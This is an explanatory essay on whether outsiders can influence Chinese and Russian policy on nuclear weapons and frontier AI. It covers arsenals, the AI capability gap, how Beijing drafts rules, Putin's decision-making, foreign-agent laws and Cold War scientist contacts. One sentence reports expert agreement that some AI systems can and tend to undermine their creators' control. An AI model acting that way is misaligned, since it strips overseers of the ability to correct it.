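# Can China and Russia be influenced toward outcomes good for humanity's long-term future?

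## What influencing China and Russia would mean, and why it matters for catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is one that could harm a large part of humanity, up to causing extinction or a permanent loss of good prospects. Nuclear war is one such risk, and many researchers count advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as another. Russia has the world's largest nuclear arsenal, while China has the fastest-growing one and the only AI industry close to that of the United States. Diplomats, scientists and charitable funders have therefore asked whether people and governments elsewhere can change how Beijing and Moscow handle these risks. They disagree about whether this is possible and which methods are worth trying.

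China and Russia are non-liberal states, where voters cannot remove the rulers in free elections and no independent courts or free press constrain them. The same question could be asked about the United States, which has nearly as many warheads as Russia and builds the strongest AI models, but a group that wants a different AI policy there can lobby Congress, go to court, or take its case to newspapers and voters. In China and Russia those channels are closed, or open only as far as the government allows, so anyone hoping to change policy has to use other means.

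### What Western action alone would leave in place

Nine states have nuclear weapons. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a tally that the Federation of American Scientists has since brought up to the start of 2026, give these estimates:

| State | Military stockpile | Total, including retired warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 |
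| China | 620 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 |
| India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea together | 510 | 510 |
| World | 9,745 | 12,187 |

The American number is based on figures the US government has declassified. Most of the other states publish almost nothing, so several of the estimates for them could be far from accurate.

China keeps nearly all its nuclear warheads in storage, with perhaps 34 deployed compared with about 1,800 for Russia, but its arsenal is growing faster than any other country's. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute reports in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that China had loaded hundreds of missiles into three new silo fields by January 2026. Even if China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have about a quarter as many as Russia or the United States has in its stockpile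 today. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that the world total of usable warheads is also rising, and is roughly 130 higher than a year earlier.

If the United States, Britain and France scrapped all their nuclear warheads, about 6,550 would remain in the world, and Russia and China would hold 6,040 of them. Nobody expects this to happen, but it shows how much of the danger Western disarmament cannot directly remove. Western restraint could reduce the danger further if it led Russian or Chinese planners to build fewer weapons, but that would itself be a form of influence on them, so we would still need to ask whether such influence works.

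In AI, by contrast, Russia has no developer near the frontier, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. China is second to the United States, though estimates of the gap vary with the test and the date. Epoch AI, a research group, found that every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average and by at least four. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier.

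The most recent figure is smaller. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the scores of publicly available models on a common index on 3 December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched the level an American model had reached 93 days earlier. Kimi is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters and run a copy. The comparison leaves out unreleased models, and a single index can hide weak spots. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers tests run by the British and American government institutes in July, reported that the earlier Kimi K3 fell significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. Estimates made during 2026 put the gap at roughly three to eight months, and it was probably nearer the lower end by December.

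Western rules therefore reach the strongest models, which is valuable, but that reach has two limits, the first of which is time. If American companies slowed down for safety and Chinese companies did not, the lead would shrink. On a simple reading, it would last three to eight months. But tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, point out that part of Chinese progress comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). A slower American frontier would give Chinese developers less to copy, so how long the lead lasted would depend on how much they could do unaided, which today's gap does not show.

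The other limit is that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. The British institute has warned that the growing cyber abilities of such models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", the technology news site The Decoder reported. American companies also release open weights, but in Raschka's comparison the best Chinese model was about three months ahead of the best American one. Winning over a single Chinese company would not be enough either. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of firms that build competitive models, including the food-delivery company Meituan, which trained its LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips. If two of these firms failed or became more cautious, the others would continue. The Chinese government is therefore the natural target for any attempt at influence, because it can impose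 rules on all of them.

### Influence and nudges

Influence here means a deliberate attempt from outside to change what a state does, by any means and whether or not it works. Accidental effects do not count, so an American laboratory has not influenced China if its published research happens to help a Chinese laboratory.

A nudge is influence that uses no force and leaves the government and its freedom to choose in place. The term comes from behavioural economics, where it refers more narrowly to changing how a choice is presented, such as by enrolling workers in a pension scheme unless they opt out. That sense would exclude nearly everything of interest between states, since even a friendly treaty offer changes what the options are worth. In the wider sense, inviting Chinese scientists to a conference on AI safety or offering the Russian government a mutual cap on missiles is a nudge, but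 bombing a missile factory or arming an opposition movement is not.

Economic sanctions and export controls, which are legal limits on selling certain goods abroad, are borderline cases of influence. They involve no violence and leave the government in office, but they are meant to make some choices painful or impossible, and a government under enough pressure no longer has much freedom to choose.

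### Four routes to a different choice

A government's choice depends on what its leaders believe, which options they have, what they stand to gain or lose from each, and who the leaders are. An outsider can try to change any of these.

Trying to change beliefs takes the fewest resources. In 2025, foreign experts and leading Chinese AI scientists met in Shanghai. *China-related AI safety and governance*, a guide from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, reports that they agreed some existing AI systems already show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control. A scientist who comes to believe this may pass it on to officials. But the agreement shows only what the participants were willing to sign, and some of the Chinese scientists may have held the view before the meeting.

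An outsider can also change a government's incentives without changing its beliefs. New START, the treaty on strategic nuclear weapons that expired in February 2026, allowed Russia and the United States 1,550 deployed warheads each. A Russian general who distrusted everything the Americans said could still see a reason to stay under the cap, because exceeding it would free the United States to do the same. Governments can also use incentives to influence the outsider. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, China broke off nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 in response to arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions. This made China's participation conditional on other US policies.

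The third route is to change the options a government has, which outsiders most often do by removing one. SIPRI judges that Western sanctions, together with the demands of the war in Ukraine, seem to have affected Russia's programme to modernise its nuclear forces. Outsiders can also add an option. Arms treaties have relied on inspectors who visit the other side's bases, and Russia, China and the United States are unlikely to admit one another's inspectors soon. The Federation of American Scientists describes a proposal for each state to count the others' launchers with satellites and other remote sensors, with their cooperation. If that worked, a government unwilling to let foreigners onto its bases could still sign an agreement.

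Changing who makes the decisions can be the most drastic route. After Japan's defeat in 1945, the American-led occupation disbanded the armed forces and oversaw a new constitution, under which the cabinet answers to an elected parliament. That took total victory over a country with no nuclear weapons, so it is hardly a model for dealing with Russia or China. A much milder version, suggested by 80,000 Hours, is for researchers who care about safety to join Chinese AI companies and rise to posts where they can shape industry standards. The guide adds that these researchers might simply speed up the technology and make the race worse.

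An attempt by any route can backfire and leave the risk larger than before. One action can also reduce risk by one route while increasing it by another. For example, a ban on selling advanced chips to China takes an option away from Chinese developers. But it may also persuade Chinese leaders that the United States means to hold their country down, which would make them less willing to listen to American warnings about safety.

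### What most parties share and what they dispute

"Good for humanity's long-term future" covers two very different kinds of aims. The first is a minimum that nearly every government can accept: no nuclear war and no loss of human control over AI. In January 2022, the leaders of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. China's "AI governance framework 2.0", published in 2025, acknowledges loss of human control as a serious threat, according to 80,000 Hours. Such statements are easy to make, and Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks after signing the first. The rulers' self-interest is more credible than their statements. A ruler in Moscow or Beijing would lose his country, and very likely his life, in a nuclear war, and he has nothing to gain from an AI system that nobody controls.

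Governments that share the minimum may still fail to act on it. A government may fear nuclear war and still run some risk of it for the sake of territory or prestige, and SIPRI finds that states increasingly treat nuclear weapons as instruments of national power. 80,000 Hours also describes an incentive problem for AI. Lower risk is a global public good, so everyone benefits when a state holds back its own developers, but that state bears the burden. China has about a fifth of the world's population and Russia less than a fiftieth, so if either government counted only its own citizens, it would count only that share of the benefit from a measure that protects everyone equally. Even a fifth of the benefit of avoiding extinction is enormous, so a selfish government would still have reason to act, but it may do too little and wait for others to go first. The Associated Press' *China closes AI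 technology gap with the U.S* (2026) describes roughly this pattern, with both countries racing to build more powerful models while expressing concern about them.

States have overcome such problems before, as in protecting the ozone layer. McMahon-Cole (2022) argues in *Great Power Coordination* that no country can deal with nuclear, AI or engineered-pandemic risks alone, and names China, the United States, India and Russia as the states whose cooperation matters most. The rulers of China and Russia already have reason to want what an outsider would ask of them on these risks.

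The other kind of aim concerns which political order is good for the long term, and on this there is no common ground. Chinese leaders regard the Communist Party's rule as the condition of their country's safety and success. Many liberals regard the same rule as a grave wrong, and some fear that AI could lead to lock-in, a state of affairs that is almost impossible to change, under a dictatorship. They would see that as a permanent loss of good prospects, and so a catastrophe by the definition given at the start. A Chinese official could say the same of a world locked into American dominance. The line between the minimum and the disputed values is therefore somewhat blurred, but it matters in practice, because a ruler who suspects that talk of shared safety is a way of weakening his hold on power has a reason to refuse even the measures that would protect him.

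### Five views

Views on whether and how China and Russia can be influenced fall roughly into five camps, though many people draw on more than one. The first holds that steady contact between scientists can help leaders see a common danger and give them workable ways to reduce it. The second favours agreements in which each side gives something up and can check that the other has done the same. The third favours pressure, arguing that China and Russia change course when their current one does them too much harm, or when they cannot get the technology they need. The fourth thinks that no restraint by such regimes will last, and that the regimes themselves must change. The fifth, the sceptics, think that both states act on their own interests and domestic politics, and that outsiders can do little to change what they do.

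## How Beijing and Moscow make decisions, and where Western policy models fail

In a democracy, people who want the government to take a danger more seriously usually follow the same route. Researchers gather evidence and convince other experts. Journalists and advocacy groups warn the public. Voters and lobbyists press legislators, who pass a law. Regulators enforce it, and anyone who thinks they aren't doing so can take them to court. Every step relies either on the free press, elections and independent courts that China and Russia lack, or on groups that can raise money and organise.

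Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the United States should spend far more on preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They base this on the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use for road safety. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and propose measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They estimate that these measures would cut the risk of such a catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

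Five billion people are at least five-ninths of the world's population, so the package lowers each American's chance of dying by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average. The US Department of Transportation's lowest value for preventing one death is $7 million, so the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, it is still worth $646 billion, well above the cost. The weak point is the 0.1, which is a judgement, though Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 is a better estimate.

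They chose this method partly because they argue that most citizens would stop supporting a policy that put unborn generations far above living people, and that no democratic government could keep such a policy up. Cost-benefit analysis starts from what citizens would pay for their own safety, so it is "democratically acceptable".

By the same calculation, if China could buy the same reduction in risk at the same price for its roughly 1.4 billion people, the package would pay for itself as long as the government valued a Chinese life at about $1 million or more. Russia has only about 145 million people, so its government would have to value a Russian life at nearly $10 million, which gives Moscow a much weaker case for paying alone. But in both countries, the calculation would have to convince the leadership rather than the voters.

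### How China makes a rule

*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, reconstructs the history of two early Chinese AI rules. It finds that Xi Jinping, the country's leader, and other top leaders gave general direction, while mid-level officials, academics, journalists and companies supplied most of the content. Many outsiders imagine that Chinese policy arrives as an order from Xi, which is mostly wrong for AI.

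One of the two covers recommendation algorithms, the programs that choose which news, videos or products each user sees. It began with a worry inside the Communist Party that software was now choosing news stories, a choice for which the party had always been able to hold a person responsible. In December 2016 Zhang Yiming, the founder of the technology company ByteDance, told a business magazine that Toutiao, his news app and then the most popular in China, did not need an editor-in-chief and did not try to teach its users any values. The *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, replied that month that algorithms made editors-in-chief more necessary than ever. In April 2018 regulators made app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

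The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, took up the matter. It had plenty of power but little technical knowledge. In early 2019 it asked an industry alliance to set up a committee led by a state research institute. The committee held workshops with academics and companies, drafted a voluntary pledge and wrote technical requirements. That December the CAC issued a first, rather crude rule on what platforms could promote. A year later the party's Central Committee listed recommendation algorithms among the subjects on which it wanted new law, and the CAC began work on a full regulation.

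Officials drafting a rule of this kind may consult more than a hundred experts, some of whom they ask to write parts of the text. The draft goes to the CAC's other bureaus, then to other ministries, then out for public comment, and then back to the ministries. The CAC published its draft in August 2021 and signed the final version in December with three other agencies. The rule took effect in March 2022, a little over five years after Zhang's interview.

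People outside the government also influenced the regulation. Sociologists had spent years studying food-delivery riders, whose apps set their routes and deadlines. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* drew on their work for a long article about riders who ran red lights to deliver on time, and sometimes died. The article spread across Chinese social media, and state media joined in the criticism. The government then added a provision to the regulation protecting workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. Advisers who helped with the drafting told Sheehan that the article and the outcry were the reason, which is unusually direct evidence of what caused a Chinese policy. But while the government accepted the complaint, police were detaining the leaders of riders' strikes during the same period.

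The regulation also created a registry in which companies must file details of their algorithms. Liu Deliang, a legal scholar, had called for one in 2016. During the drafting, another expert pointed to a directory in which New York City lists the algorithms its own agencies use, and Sheehan thinks the idea could have come from either source. The New York example reached the drafters because a Chinese expert they trusted found it useful. An outsider could use the same channel, though this case does not count as influence in the sense used here, because New York was not trying to change Chinese policy.

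Companies also lobby, with mixed results. When regulators turned to deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings made with AI), the technology company Tencent worried that they would stifle a new industry. Its research institute published a report that stressed the tools' many good uses and proposed a more neutral term, "deep synthesis". The CAC adopted the term and something like the report's broad definition, so the final rule covered AI-generated text and many other things that nobody had called deepfakes.

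Most steps of the Western model have a rough counterpart in China. Experts matter, but they speak to regulators more than to voters. Officials heed public anger as a warning of unrest. Ministries bargain, within limits set by the party, over questions that a legislature would settle elsewhere. Enforcement is quite different. Regulators often issue a quick rule as a trial, watch what happens and replace it with a stricter one. They also stretch their powers. The registry began as a simple filing system, but in 2023 officials started to withhold acceptance until they were satisfied that a chatbot was safe, which made registration close to a licence. The rules give Chinese citizens some protection from companies but none from the state.

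China makes nuclear policy differently from AI regulation. The Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, controls the nuclear forces, and it does not publish draft policies or invite comments. Knowing how to get an idea into an AI regulation is therefore very little help in influencing how many missiles China builds.

### Who handles AI risk in Beijing

No single body in Beijing is responsible for the risks of frontier AI. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* both mapped the field in mid-2026, after Washington and Beijing had agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. Sheehan warns that parts of his account are informed speculation, because outsiders can see little of the rivalry between agencies. Their two maps agree on roughly this division of work:

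| Body | Work on AI | Limits as a partner for foreigners |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Writes and enforces binding rules; runs registration and testing of models | Has focused on political content and has little experience of technical talks with foreign officials |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Plans the economy; coordinates AI policy among ministries | Is not a technical agency, and its coordinating role is unofficial |
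| Ministry of Science and Technology | Advises top leaders on the long-term course of science | Has had only an indirect part in AI rules since 2023 |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Sets industrial standards; its institutes test and certify systems | Deals mainly with industry |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Represents China in international talks | Lacks the technical staff and the rank to direct other ministries |
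| Ministries of State Security and Public Security | Handle intelligence, cyber threats and policing | Seldom deal openly with foreigners on AI |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Links universities and laboratories, several of which test models | Has no power to regulate and does no testing of its own |

A few party leaders above these bodies hold the real authority. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, chairs the party commission that oversees the CAC. Ding Xuexiang chairs a similar commission for science and technology. He Lifeng, a vice premier, once ran the National Development and Reform Commission and now leads economic talks with the United States. The armed forces follow AI through a separate channel.

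Sheehan sees the same problem across the whole system, where the people best placed to talk to Americans often have little power, and those with power often have little experience of foreigners or interest in meeting them. A diplomat may win over the Foreign Ministry, but the ministry cannot give the CAC orders. A foreign scientist who convinces a colleague at a Shanghai laboratory may have more influence if that colleague later advises the people who write technical standards, though the scientist will rarely be able to tell whether this happened.

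### Pressure from below in China

Two large experiments show when Chinese officials respond to ordinary people. In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, Chen, Pan and Xu (2016) posted a request on the websites of 2,103 county governments. In it, a fictitious man said that he and his wife had lost their jobs and asked for help getting Dibao, a minimum-income benefit. Each county received one of four versions, chosen at random.

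With the plain version, 32% of counties replied. The reply rate rose by about 10 percentage points when the man added that others nearby had the same problem and that they would see what they could do together. It rose by 8 points when he said he would have to report the matter to higher officials. Claiming to be a loyal, long-standing party member added only 4 points, which could easily be chance. The hint of joint action also made counties more likely to reply publicly. But replying takes little effort, and the study did not test whether pressure leads officials to do anything more demanding.

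*Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) did test that. China has automatic sensors at 24,620 large industrial plants, which together produce over three-quarters of the country's industrial emissions. Regulators and the public can see the readings, yet a third of the firms broke the limits at least once in 2019. For eight months, Chinese volunteers complained whenever a plant randomly assigned to a treatment group exceeded its limits. Some complained privately to the regulator or the firm, and others complained publicly to the regulator on Weibo, a social media site similar to Twitter.

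Compared with plants that drew no complaints, private complaints cut a plant's later violations by about 25%, while public complaints with nearly the same wording cut them by more than 60%. The researchers also gave some Weibo posts ten extra "likes" and "shares", when a typical post got fewer than one. This made officials nearly 65% more likely to inspect the plant. The officials already had the pollution readings, so the only new information in the complaints was that people were unhappy. Buntaine and colleagues conclude that public complaints made regulators care less about economic growth and more about avoiding unrest.

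Both experiments tested how local officials responded to complaints that national policy already supported. Dibao is a national programme, and the central government had encouraged citizens to report polluters since 2006. Neither study shows that the public can change what the national leadership wants. It is also much harder to stir up anger about an AI disaster that has not happened than about smoke from the factory next door. And public pressure works in China because officials fear unrest, so they would see a foreign group's attempt to organise it as an attempt to cause unrest.

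### How Russia decides

In Russia, Vladimir Putin makes the main decisions. He appoints the heads of the security services, the defence minister and the other members of the Security Council, a body of senior officials that he chairs. On 21 February 2022, three days before the full invasion of Ukraine, state television showed him calling on its members one by one to support recognising two breakaway Ukrainian regions as independent states. When Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, suggested giving the West one last chance to negotiate, Putin told him to speak plainly. Naryshkin then said he supported recognition.

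Russia's parliament confirms what the president has already decided. Putin announced in a speech on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its part in New START, and both chambers approved the step the next day. China's rule on algorithms, by contrast, went through years of committees, drafts and comments.

Putin still depends on others to inform him and carry out his orders. On nuclear weapons, the General Staff draws up the plans, a directorate of the Defence Ministry guards the warheads, and the Foreign Ministry handles negotiations. The security services report to him on foreign threats and domestic disloyalty. Each of these institutions can shape what he hears, and each has its own reasons to describe the West as dangerous. The Foreign Ministry's negotiators have the most contact with Western officials, but probably less influence on Putin in these matters than the generals and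 the security services. Outsiders face a similar problem in China but have more ways around it there.

Russian scientists have deep knowledge of nuclear weapons and arms control, and some of them still advise the government. But contact with foreigners has become dangerous, and a physicist invited to a workshop in Geneva has to consider the risk of arrest. Since 2022 the authorities have arrested several specialists in hypersonic flight from one institute in Novosibirsk and charged them with treason. Their colleagues protested in an open letter that the institute had checked the men's conference papers for secrets before they presented them. In 2024 a court sentenced one of the accused, Anatoly Maslov, to 14 years in prison.

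The press and advocacy groups have even less room to operate. A law of March 2022 allows up to 15 years in prison for spreading what the authorities regard as false information about the armed forces, and most independent news organisations have closed or moved abroad. Public discontent can still have some effect on domestic policy. In 2018, after protests and a fall in his ratings, Putin reduced the proposed new pension age for women from 63 to 60. But he has more reason to worry about the men around him than about voters. The biggest open challenge to his rule came from a former ally, Yevgeny Prigozhin, whose Wagner mercenaries marched towards Moscow in June 2023.

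### How much depends on the leader

If one person decides, a great deal may depend on who that person is. This is hard to prove by comparing good and bad leaders, because a crisis can bring a bad leader to power as well as result from having one. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accident, since the timing of such deaths is unrelated to the state of the economy.

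Kellogg Insight's *Do Leaders Matter?*, an article from Jones's business school, describes a study of 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of these leaders, 65 died of natural causes in office and 12 died in accidents. The economists could measure growth before and after 57 of these deaths. Growth tended to change when an autocrat died but not when a democratic leader did, and it changed most where the leader had faced the fewest constraints. Their estimates imply that a leader one standard deviation better than average raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year.

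China seems to fit the pattern, with growth averaging 5.9% a year after Mao Zedong's death in 1976, but *National Leadership and Economic Growth* points out that a single case may be a coincidence. The study also shows only that leaders affect economic growth on average. Still, a ruler who can change a whole economy can presumably also change a nuclear policy that far fewer people control. Outsiders' best opportunity may therefore be a change of leader that they did nothing to bring about.

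Autocrats also differ in how likely they are to be punished at home if they make a public threat and then back down. *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008), by the political scientist Jessica Weeks, argues that this depends on whether other powerful people can act together against the leader. Senior officials in a one-party state sometimes can, but under a personalist ruler they seldom dare, because they owe him their jobs and his security services watch them. Foreign governments that understand this should take a one-party state's threats more seriously than a personalist ruler's. In records of military disputes after 1945, Weeks found that states resisted threats from personalist rulers more often, and treated threats from one-party states much like those from democracies. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser later objected that many of these disputes involved no real attempt to coerce anyone,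 which weakens the evidence.

Putin's Russia fits Weeks's description of personalist rule. China used to be a good example of the one-party type, but it abolished the presidency's two-term limit in 2018 and Xi has since purged many senior generals, so it now falls between the two. If Weeks is right, Putin could drop a demand or accept a treaty at little risk to his position, which makes him easier to bargain with than a leader who has to satisfy a party. But he could also break the treaty at little risk, so any promise he makes needs strong verification.

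### Laws on foreign-funded groups

Outsiders who pay local groups to make their case, as they might in the West, will run into laws written to prevent this. China's law on overseas non-governmental organisations took effect in January 2017 and puts foreign non-profit groups under police supervision. To open an office, a group must find a Chinese state body willing to sponsor it and then register with the Ministry of Public Security or one of its provincial branches. A group without an office can run a temporary project if a Chinese partner files the paperwork. Foreign groups may not carry out or fund "political activities", which the law does not define. Chinese people and organisations may not take money from a foreign group that has neither registered nor filed.

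One article of the law leaves exchanges between Chinese and foreign universities, hospitals and scientific institutes to separate rules. A Chinese and a foreign university can therefore hold a joint workshop on testing AI models without going through the police, but a foreign charity could not legally pay for a campaign to slow AI down. Jordan Schneider, who hosts the ChinaTalk podcast, wrote a proposal in 2022 to donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to give. He ruled out using their American money to pay scholars in mainland China for work meant to shape Chinese opinion or policy. He suggested spending it instead on improving American knowledge of China, a field in which he counted only about 700 researchers outside the US government.

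Russia's laws are harsher. The 2012 "foreign agent" law required groups that received foreign money and took part in political activity to register with the Justice Ministry and label their publications. Since December 2022 the ministry has been able to list any person or group it considers to be under foreign influence, without showing that they received foreign money. People on the list may not teach children, organise public events or receive state funding.

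A 2015 Russian law on "undesirable organisations" lets prosecutors ban a foreign group with the Foreign Ministry's agreement and without going to court. A Russian who takes part in a banned group's work faces a fine for a first offence and up to four years in prison for a repeat offence. Anyone who organises the group's work in Russia faces up to six years.

Russia's pressure on foreign groups has affected people working on nuclear dangers as well as campaigners for democracy. The MacArthur Foundation, long a major funder of nuclear security research, closed its Moscow office in 2015 after Russian senators put it on a list of groups they wanted to ban. In April 2022 the Justice Ministry shut the Carnegie Moscow Center, where some of Russia's best-known arms-control specialists had worked. A year later prosecutors gave the label "undesirable" to Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group that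 had spent decades drawing attention to Russia's old nuclear submarines and radioactive waste. Russian and Western experts can still meet, but the Russians who come will mostly be people the state has approved.

### What carries over, and where the contrast is too sharp

Technical evidence carries over best, at least to China, where regulators know they lack expertise and seek it. The evidence has to reach them through Chinese experts, and it helps if those experts can connect it to something the party already worries about, as the sociologists did with their work on delivery riders. Foreign-run publicity, lobbying and lawsuits do not carry over. In Russia, even experts have little access, and an idea has to reach Putin or one of the few people who brief him. This can occasionally be an advantage, because a centralised state can act quickly on a new idea once its leader accepts it, as the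 political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued about the Soviet Union.

Western governments often depart from the model too. If the United States worked as the model describes, it would already have bought the protection that Shulman and Thornley recommend. They find that it seriously underspends, and with less cautious assumptions they put the benefits at more than twenty times the cost. Their estimates could be too high, but much lower ones would still justify the spending. Legislators respond to voters, who rarely demand protection from a disaster that has never happened.

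American policy on AI has also resembled the bargaining between ministries in Beijing. In June 2026 the White House issued an executive order, without a vote in Congress, that set up a process for testing the most capable models. Asia Society describes several agencies competing to run it. Developers can choose to give the government up to 30 days of access before release, whereas China has had binding rules on some uses of AI since 2022. CAISI, the American centre with the most expertise in testing, has no power to block a model. In April the White House forced out its new head after four days because he had worked for the AI company Anthropic.

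The difference is even smaller on nuclear weapons. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent, and presidents withdrew from major arms treaties with Moscow in 2002 and 2019 without a vote in Congress. Changes of government can also undo cooperation. The American and Chinese governments held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but did not continue it after the administration changed in Washington.

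The deeper difference is in how a government's mistakes can be corrected. American critics who lose the argument over AI testing or a treaty can keep campaigning until the next election and beyond. In China, critics can sometimes get a rule changed if the leadership is willing to listen. In Russia, a decision on nuclear weapons stands until Putin changes his mind or is replaced.

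## The view that contact between scientists works

Even a ruler who controls the press and the courts cannot work out alone whether a missile shield would stop an attack or whether an AI system is safe. He has to ask specialists, who often know foreigners in their field and read the same research. If those foreigners convince the specialists of a danger, or show them a practical way to reduce it, the specialists can take the argument to a ruler who already trusts them. This approach involves no threat and no demand for a concession, so it is the closest of the five to a pure nudge.

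Much of this contact is unofficial dialogue, also called Track 2, in which experts meet without speaking for their governments. The best evidence that it can work comes from the Soviet Union, where the Communist Party decided who could travel abroad and what anyone could publish.

### From Pugwash to the ABM Treaty

Twenty-two scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash in July 1957 to talk about nuclear weapons. Later conferences kept the village's name. American members mostly came as private citizens, but Soviet members needed the Communist Party's permission. *The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista, 1995) uses the party's archives to trace one request. In January 1960 Joseph Rotblat, who ran Pugwash, proposed a meeting in Geneva to help settle technical disagreements in the official talks on banning nuclear tests. The president of the Soviet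 Academy of Sciences asked the party's Central Committee to let a delegation go, and the committee's Secretariat took up the matter in February. This control limited what Soviet scientists could say abroad, but it probably also meant that powerful people wanted to know what the scientists had heard.

The most important argument of the 1960s was about missile defence. The Soviet Union was building interceptors around Moscow, and its leaders saw nothing wrong with defending a city. When President Lyndon Johnson and his defence secretary pressed for limits at a summit in June 1967, Premier Alexei Kosygin angrily refused. Meanwhile, American physicists were telling senior Soviet physicists that an attacker could defeat such defences with fairly simple countermeasures, and that trying to build them would make things worse because each side would add missiles to be sure of getting through. Von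 Hippel (2013), in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers*, recalls that Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) went to Moscow five times in the late 1960s to make this case.

In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each side to two small defended areas. The Soviet position had reversed in five years. Von Hippel, an American physicist who took part in the later contacts, claims only that the scientists' discussions helped lay the foundation for the treaty. A stronger claim would be hard to support, because American officials were making the same argument to Soviet officials, and because the United States had its own missile defence programme, so Moscow also stood to gain from a mutual limit.

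### Velikhov's committee and the American monitors

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to shoot down nuclear missiles, partly from space. A few months later a new committee of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, chaired by the fusion physicist Evgeny Velikhov, wrote to FAS. The committee recalled that American scientists had once talked their Soviet colleagues out of missile defence, and asked whether the Americans had changed their minds. Stone and von Hippel, then the director and chairman of FAS, replied that they had not. In November 1983 they went to Moscow and met Velikhov, who had often visited Princeton, von Hippel's university, for fusion research.

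The exchanges that followed gave Soviet scientists a detailed view of the American debate. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long criticised missile defence, explained that laser stations in orbit would be easy to attack and that a defender would struggle to tell real warheads from lightweight decoys. In 1984 two of Velikhov's deputies, Roald Sagdeev and Andrei Kokoshin, led a study advising the Soviet government not to copy SDI, because countermeasures would work better and cost much less.

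Von Hippel and his colleagues did not yet know that Velikhov was also advising Mikhail Gorbachev, who became party leader in March 1985. That September Gorbachev told *Time* magazine that missile defence was "sheer fantasy". Over the next two years his government phased out most of its SDI-like programmes.

Gorbachev's first arms-control initiative was to stop Soviet nuclear tests from 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and to invite the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration declined. It wanted to test new warheads, and it argued that nobody could verify a halt. At a conference in Copenhagen that October, Velikhov suggested to von Hippel that a private organisation might verify the halt, since the American government would not.

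*How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) describes how this came about. In May 1986 Velikhov and von Hippel held a workshop in Moscow. There Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed that his group and the Soviet Academy run seismic stations together around both countries' test sites. Velikhov sought the government's approval over a weekend and signed an agreement. On 9 July American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan and began to set up three stations around the Semipalatinsk test site. Their instruments recorded high-frequency vibrations, which help to distinguish an explosion from an earthquake.

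The Americans arrived only just in time. Gorbachev had Velikhov brief the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, and many members disliked letting Americans into the area around a test site without getting anything in return. Gorbachev then wondered aloud whether the project should go ahead. Velikhov later told von Hippel that he had apologised and said the Americans "are already here".

Velikhov used the same method again. In 1987 he invited American congressmen and journalists to see a large radar in Siberia that the US government had called a violation of the ABM Treaty. Two years later the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation, and the Soviet government began to tear the radar down. In 1989 Velikhov took Americans to a laser site that the Pentagon had presented as part of a secret Soviet version of SDI. They found lasers so weak that an American weapons expert who saw the photographs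 called them toys.

### Why a closed state could change quickly

Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), uses these events to explain how foreigners could influence the Soviet Union, even though one would expect a secretive, centralised state to be the hardest kind to influence, especially on nuclear weapons. Foreigners did find it hard to get a hearing, since they needed a Soviet partner with access to the leader, and a leader who was looking for new ideas. But once such a leader accepted an idea, no independent legislature or court could hold it up, and he could overrule the generals.

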